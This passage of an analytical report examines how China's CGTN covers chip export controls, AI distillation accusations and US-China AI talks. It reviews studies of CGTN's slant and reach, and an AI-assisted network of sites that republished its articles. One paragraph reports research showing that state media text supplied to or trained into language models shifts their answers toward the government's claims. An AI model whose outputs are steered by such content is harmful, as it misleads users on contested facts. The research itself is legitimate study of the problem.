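CGTN's *China revises catalog of technologies subject to export controls* (2025) is a plain administrative notice that China had "updated" its list, with one addition, three removals and one change. By contrast, CGTN's report on the H20 presented the US relaxation as a reason to demand further relaxation. In the same report, the ministry said that China had approved exports of controlled items "in accordance with the law", but that US guidance on Huawei's chips rested on "unwarranted allegations". Rhodium Group describes China's licensing of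 raw materials as "coercive leverage", which is similar to what Chinese officials say about US export controls.

CGTN attributed these judgements to the ministry. The slant comes from relying on one source for both stories, since a ministry is unlikely to criticise its own rules. This is a single pair of reports, and the match is imperfect because the new entry in the Chinese catalogue concerned battery materials, a less contentious subject than AI chips.

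### The distillation accusation

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another, usually a larger and more capable one. The White House memo of April 2026 alleged that Chinese entities were distilling American models on an "industrial scale". OpenAI and Anthropic had already accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of doing so, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

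In its news report, CGTN described the memo only as "the US accusation of China regarding intellectual property of AI laboratories". It reported that Guo considered the claims "utterly groundless" but did not explain what they were or use the word "distillation". CGTN's commentary was more informative. Xu defined distillation correctly, gave the substance of the allegation and accepted that worries about intellectual property should not be dismissed.

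Xu's main defence, that distillation is a normal engineering method, is true but does not answer the complaint. A company compressing its own large model into a cheaper one is different from a company extracting a rival's capabilities against the rival's wishes. CGTN's 2025 article has the same weakness. It says that Google, Microsoft and Meta all use distillation, but not on whose models. It reports a former White House adviser's suggestion that DeepSeek may have used distillation to learn from OpenAI's models, but does not say whether DeepSeek did so.

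Chinese officials have combined this defence with a denial. In July 2026 the commerce ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that the practice was common in both countries, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, a note from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. Both claims could be true, but the fact that a practice is common is not evidence that Chinese companies have avoided it.

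The accusation became more specific on 8 September 2026, when the FBI and two other US security agencies issued a joint advisory. They named six companies and the American models each had allegedly targeted, according to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*. The agencies also said the Chinese government was probably aware of the activity, the Associated Press (2026) reported.

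Three searches found no CGTN report on the advisory, though CGTN may still have covered it. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) gave the commerce ministry's reply at length. The report included the phrase "industrial-scale", but left out the names of the agencies and companies and the claim about the government. The ministry countered that some American firms had disclosed distilling Chinese models, but did not name them. It threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese AI companies, but also offered "constructive and professional discussions".

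### Talks with Washington

CGTN has reported such offers in a much friendlier tone. On 19 May 2026, less than a month after its item on "technological coercion", it published *China and US agree to launch intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Guo said that the two countries, as "major AI powers", should work together, and that Xi and Donald Trump had agreed on the dialogue during Trump's visit to China. The short report did not mention the chip controls or distillation, although both were obvious sources of friction for the talks.

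CGTN's *China says it is willing to maintain communication with US on AI* (2026) ran on 28 September. The headline gave only the warmest part of Guo's more guarded answer. According to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), a journalist had asked whether dialogue between the two countries would be a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide. Guo replied that the UN should remain the main channel and described talks with Washington as one useful path.

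The offer to talk had substance. By mid-October the two governments had made progress on AI safety and on a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026). Guo was the spokesperson in CGTN's hostile report in April and in both friendly ones. The change of tone is therefore better evidence of what the Foreign Ministry wanted to stress on a given day than of any shift in CGTN's own view of the United States.

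## What studies and investigations of CGTN have found

### Neutral on American voters, one-sided on China

Moore and Colley (2022) collected what CGTN and RT published about US politics on their websites, Twitter, Facebook and YouTube from 29 September to 10 November 2020, the six weeks around the presidential election. They gathered 1,254 articles from the websites alone, compared with the nine programmes in Ofcom's cases.

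The two researchers labelled each article with the topics, people and groups it covered. They began with 209 labels, merged them into 113 and relabelled all the articles. When they compared their separate topic labels on a tenth of the articles, they agreed 89.1% of the time. They judged tone and style by close reading, which is harder for others to check.

| Measure | CGTN | RT |
|---|---|---|
| Website articles on US politics | 515 | 739 |
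| Articles mentioning Hunter Biden, Joe Biden's son, whom RT accused of corruption | 3 | 51 |
| Articles on civil unrest | 13 | 82 |
| Share of articles on the voting process that mentioned fraud claims | 24.5% | 61% |
| Explainers, as a share of all articles | 8.7% | None |
| Share of all tweets that mentioned the outlet's own country | 22.7% | 8.1% |

CGTN took no side in the election, while RT openly favoured Donald Trump and repeated his campaign's claims of fraud. CGTN ran 23 articles on Democrats and 22 on Republicans, explained the electoral college, and published a piece on how well Denver ran its vote. When it reported the fraud claims, it often called them baseless. It criticised Trump over Covid-19 and his policy towards China, but one of its opinion pieces said both candidates were competing to be more anti-China.

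Moore and Colley call CGTN's approach "surface neutrality". They argue that its impartial manner on other countries' politics cloaks steady promotion of China.

Most of the evidence for the second half of that claim is in a companion article on the same material. Of CGTN's 515 articles, 156 mentioned China and 93 explicitly compared it with the United States. In those 93, the researchers found no criticism of China and no favourable description of the United States. The most common theme, in 45% of them, was that the US government or media misrepresent China. 41% portrayed the United States as destabilising the world, and 32% portrayed it as badly governed, usually with Covid-19 as the example. The researchers accept that some of the criticisms were accurate. The United States did report far more Covid-19 cases than China in 2020, so CGTN could give a one-sided picture by selecting which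 facts to report.

CGTN's opinion pieces on the election carried disclaimers like those on its AI commentaries. The companion article gives these disclaimers little weight because every column on the United States and China took the same side. It also states that a Party member reviews each CGTN article before publication. If so, the disclaimers identify the writer without disclosing this review.

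The comparison with RT is limited because RT was so partisan in 2020 that almost any other outlet would look restrained beside it, and Moore and Colley did not code an independent broadcaster in the same way. They also picked the 93 articles for comparing the two countries, so these were the articles most likely to contain a flattering contrast.

CGTN's neutrality on the vote may also have reflected government policy rather than a journalistic choice. Officially, China considered the election an American domestic affair and took no side. The companion article argues that CGTN was signalling respect for other countries' sovereignty, partly in the hope that they would respect China's in return. On that reading, the neutral and the hostile articles followed the same policy.

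Fearon and Rodrigues (2019) had earlier found a tension in CGTN's reporting on China itself, between neutral, factual coverage and promotion of the Party line. Their finding qualifies the companion article's starker one. CGTN can report Chinese affairs plainly, as it did with the 2025 revision of China's export catalogue.

These studies suggest that CGTN will be one-sided on chip controls and distillation, because both are disputes between China and the United States, the kind of subject on which it was one-sided in 2020. Two CGTN news reports that omitted Washington's security reason fit that pattern. The studies are less useful for predicting how CGTN will report on AI governance in Kenya or at the UN, for example, where there may be no American position to rebut.

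### Measuring the coverage of AI

None of these studies measures how CGTN covers AI, though others may. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) introduces WorldStateMedia, a dataset that could make such a study easier. It contains the full text of 118 million state media articles in 114 languages, taken from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages for training language models. The dataset also labels each outlet by how much its government controls it.

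China accounts for 2.35 million of the English pages, all from outlets labelled state-controlled. The researchers' worked examples include Xinhua but not CGTN, so anyone planning a study would first have to check whether CGTN's website is in the data. If it is, they could extract its articles on AI and code them much as Moore and Colley coded the election coverage. They could also code articles from independent public broadcasters in the dataset as a comparison, which the election study lacked.

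Such a study could cover the first US chip controls and Xi's 2023 initiative but not the founding of WAICO, because the English pages stop in mid-2025. It would also leave out television. The dataset holds only the pages that web crawlers reached and FineWeb's filters kept, so it is a poor guide to how much CGTN published on a subject. Another problem is that the same article can appear in several crawls. Li and colleagues estimate that removing all duplicates would cut the 118 million articles to 58 million.

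### Whether the coverage persuades anyone

A survey experiment in 19 countries offers the best evidence that CGTN can change minds. Mattingly and colleagues ran it in 2022 on every inhabited continent, according to a team member's article in The Diplomat (2024). They published the results in a political science journal as *Chinese State Media Persuades a Global Audience* (2025).

Domino Theory's *Chinese Messaging More Effective Than America's* describes an experiment in which participants answered questions on a six-point scale, watched videos and then answered again. One group saw four clips from CGTN, another saw four from Voice of America and other US government-funded broadcasters, and a third saw two of each. A control group watched two nature videos.

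CSIS's *Chinese State Media Abroad More Effective Than Expected* reports that only 16% of people in the control group preferred China's political system to the American one. The Chinese clips shifted opinion more than the American clips did. CSIS suggests that this may be partly because most people already preferred the American system, which left American messages less room to improve the United States' standing. The result therefore does not show that CGTN makes better videos than Voice of America.

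The experiment measured how watching CGTN affects people, not whether they would choose to watch it. Participants saw the clips as part of a survey, and the views they reported soon afterwards may not last. The questions were about political and economic systems and global leadership. A viewer who comes to think better of China's government might trust its proposals on AI more, but Mattingly and colleagues did not test that.

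Another experiment, using TikTok videos, found nearly the opposite. Traditional Chinese state media caused a backlash among viewers, while foreign influencers sympathetic to China made them view the country more favourably. Both results could be right, since the clips, the platform and the audiences may all have affected how viewers responded. But given these mixed findings, it is unsafe to assume that a CGTN report helps China's image wherever it appears.

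CGTN's online followers also seem fairly passive. The broadcaster claimed more than 150 million of them, but in Moore and Colley's sample, an RT follower on Facebook was 79.5 times more likely to comment on a post than a CGTN follower. Moore and Colley caution that habits differ between countries and that they could not establish the cause. Comments are also a poor measure of persuasion, because people comment on posts that annoy them too.

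CGTN's style may be dry because it has to please the Party as well as foreigners. The companion article describes the Party as a probable key audience, because CGTN reproduces so many official statements word for word and its journalists need to show political loyalty. The article also cites experts inside China who have complained that foreign-facing media put official lines first, making the Party their real audience.

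The view that CGTN's editors write for their superiors in Beijing is an inference from the content, since the researchers found no systematic public data on who watches CGTN. They also name two other likely audiences: English-speaking Chinese people abroad and foreign officials or opinion-formers. CGTN also tries to reach foreigners, as its press release on Xi's 2026 speech shows. Editors writing for their superiors can still produce a clip that persuades someone in a survey, so the experiment does not really conflict with this view.

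State media can also reach people through AI systems. Li and colleagues gave four language models state media articles to consult while answering 720 questions about disputed territories. The articles moved the answers towards the claims of the country whose state media published them, most strongly when the articles were in English, the language governments use to address foreigners. Li and colleagues also cite a finding by Waight and others that further training on Chinese state-coordinated media made models more favourable to the Chinese government.

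How much this matters for CGTN is unclear. State media made up only about 0.2% of the English web pages in the 2025 data, and the four models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, are now old. The territorial experiment pooled each country's outlets, so it cannot isolate CGTN's influence. Its findings on questions about who owns an island also might not apply to questions about chip controls.

### The sites that copied CGTN

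In August 2025 Graphika, a US company that investigates online influence campaigns, described a network of websites that republished CGTN's articles as their own. Its report, *Falsos Amigos*, identified 11 web domains and 16 social media accounts. Ten of the sites, including NewsAmigo, KhabarAsia and Actu Méridien, were active and published in English, French, Spanish and Vietnamese.

Graphika judged that the operators "almost certainly" used AI to summarise or translate the articles, a term it uses for a likelihood of at least 95%. The texts were full of emojis and flowery openings, and some ended by addressing "young global citizens and business innovators". Instructions for an AI image generator, left in the code of several sites, also show whom the operators hoped to reach, with one specifying "children aged 8-16".

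The timing of the articles pointed to a close link between the sites and CGTN. CGTN posted one article at 4:30 a.m. Beijing time on 26 June 2025, and all ten active sites carried versions with the same timestamp. This is strong evidence that a single system ran the sites, but weaker evidence that CGTN ran them, because software that copies an article can also copy its timestamp.

Graphika also found other clues about who ran the sites. All 11 domains were registered through Alibaba with an address in China. The security certificate for one listed a state-owned company that CCTV and CGTN had set up jointly. The name behind a Facebook advertisement matched the LinkedIn profile of an employee of CGTN Digital, the network's online arm, but Graphika could not confirm that it was the same person. It concluded that the operators were very likely in China but did not name them.

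This was information laundering, meaning that the sites hid where their material came from, but they did it badly. Every article ended with a "Reference(s)" box that linked to the CGTN original, and some pictures still had the CGTN logo. Someone who saw only a headline on Facebook probably could not have identified the source.

Viginum, the French government agency that monitors foreign digital interference, named the operator on 4 June 2026. It had found 13 sites by then and called the operation "Fawn Mianju". According to Domino Theory, which drew on a report in the French newspaper *Le Monde*, the main evidence was a login trace left by the administrator of Actu Méridien that identified him as a senior project manager at CGTN Digital. His page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, included projects for connecting websites to language models. Viginum also found a hidden page on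 Actu Méridien modelled on CGTN's website.

The login trace is much better evidence than a Chinese registration address, which thousands of unrelated sites share. But it ties only one manager to one site. The case for the rest depends on features the sites shared, including advertising codes, security certificates and almost identical content. The trace also doesn't show who at CGTN approved the project. A private sideline seems unlikely, though, because the operators bought advertising and ran Actu Méridien on several servers, which a Viginum analyst took as a sign of "an actor with resources".

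The article counts are less certain. According to one account of Viginum's study, CGTN published nearly 3,000 articles from late 2025, and the network adapted more than 2,300 of them, often within an hour. The network's first sites date from December 2024, so if the counts do start in late 2025, they leave out most of its first year.

AI was among the subjects the network promoted. According to *Le Monde*, Actu Méridien's articles praised Chinese aerospace and artificial intelligence, presented China as the leader of the Global South and described how France would benefit from siding with Chinese interests. Graphika had listed other topics, including US tariffs, Ukraine and tensions between Iran and Israel, and found that the articles generally portrayed the United States negatively. Neither *Le Monde* nor Graphika says what share of the articles were about AI, or whether any discussed its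 regulation.

Few people seem to have read the network's articles. The active Facebook pages had between 3,000 and 6,000 followers, but most posts received almost no reaction. Actu Méridien's first posts drew up to 2,000 likes each, but its posts in late April 2025 drew only one each, so Graphika suspected that someone had inflated the early numbers. Viginum found that the network had advertised in 89 countries, mainly in French-speaking Africa, and that its articles rarely passed about 15,000 views. Users in Burundi who did little except endorse Chinese pages supplied 39% of the likes on the network's most popular posts.

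*Le Monde* called the operation a failure, and Actu Méridien had been inactive for months when Viginum published its findings. Domino Theory's report includes no response from CGTN or the Chinese government.
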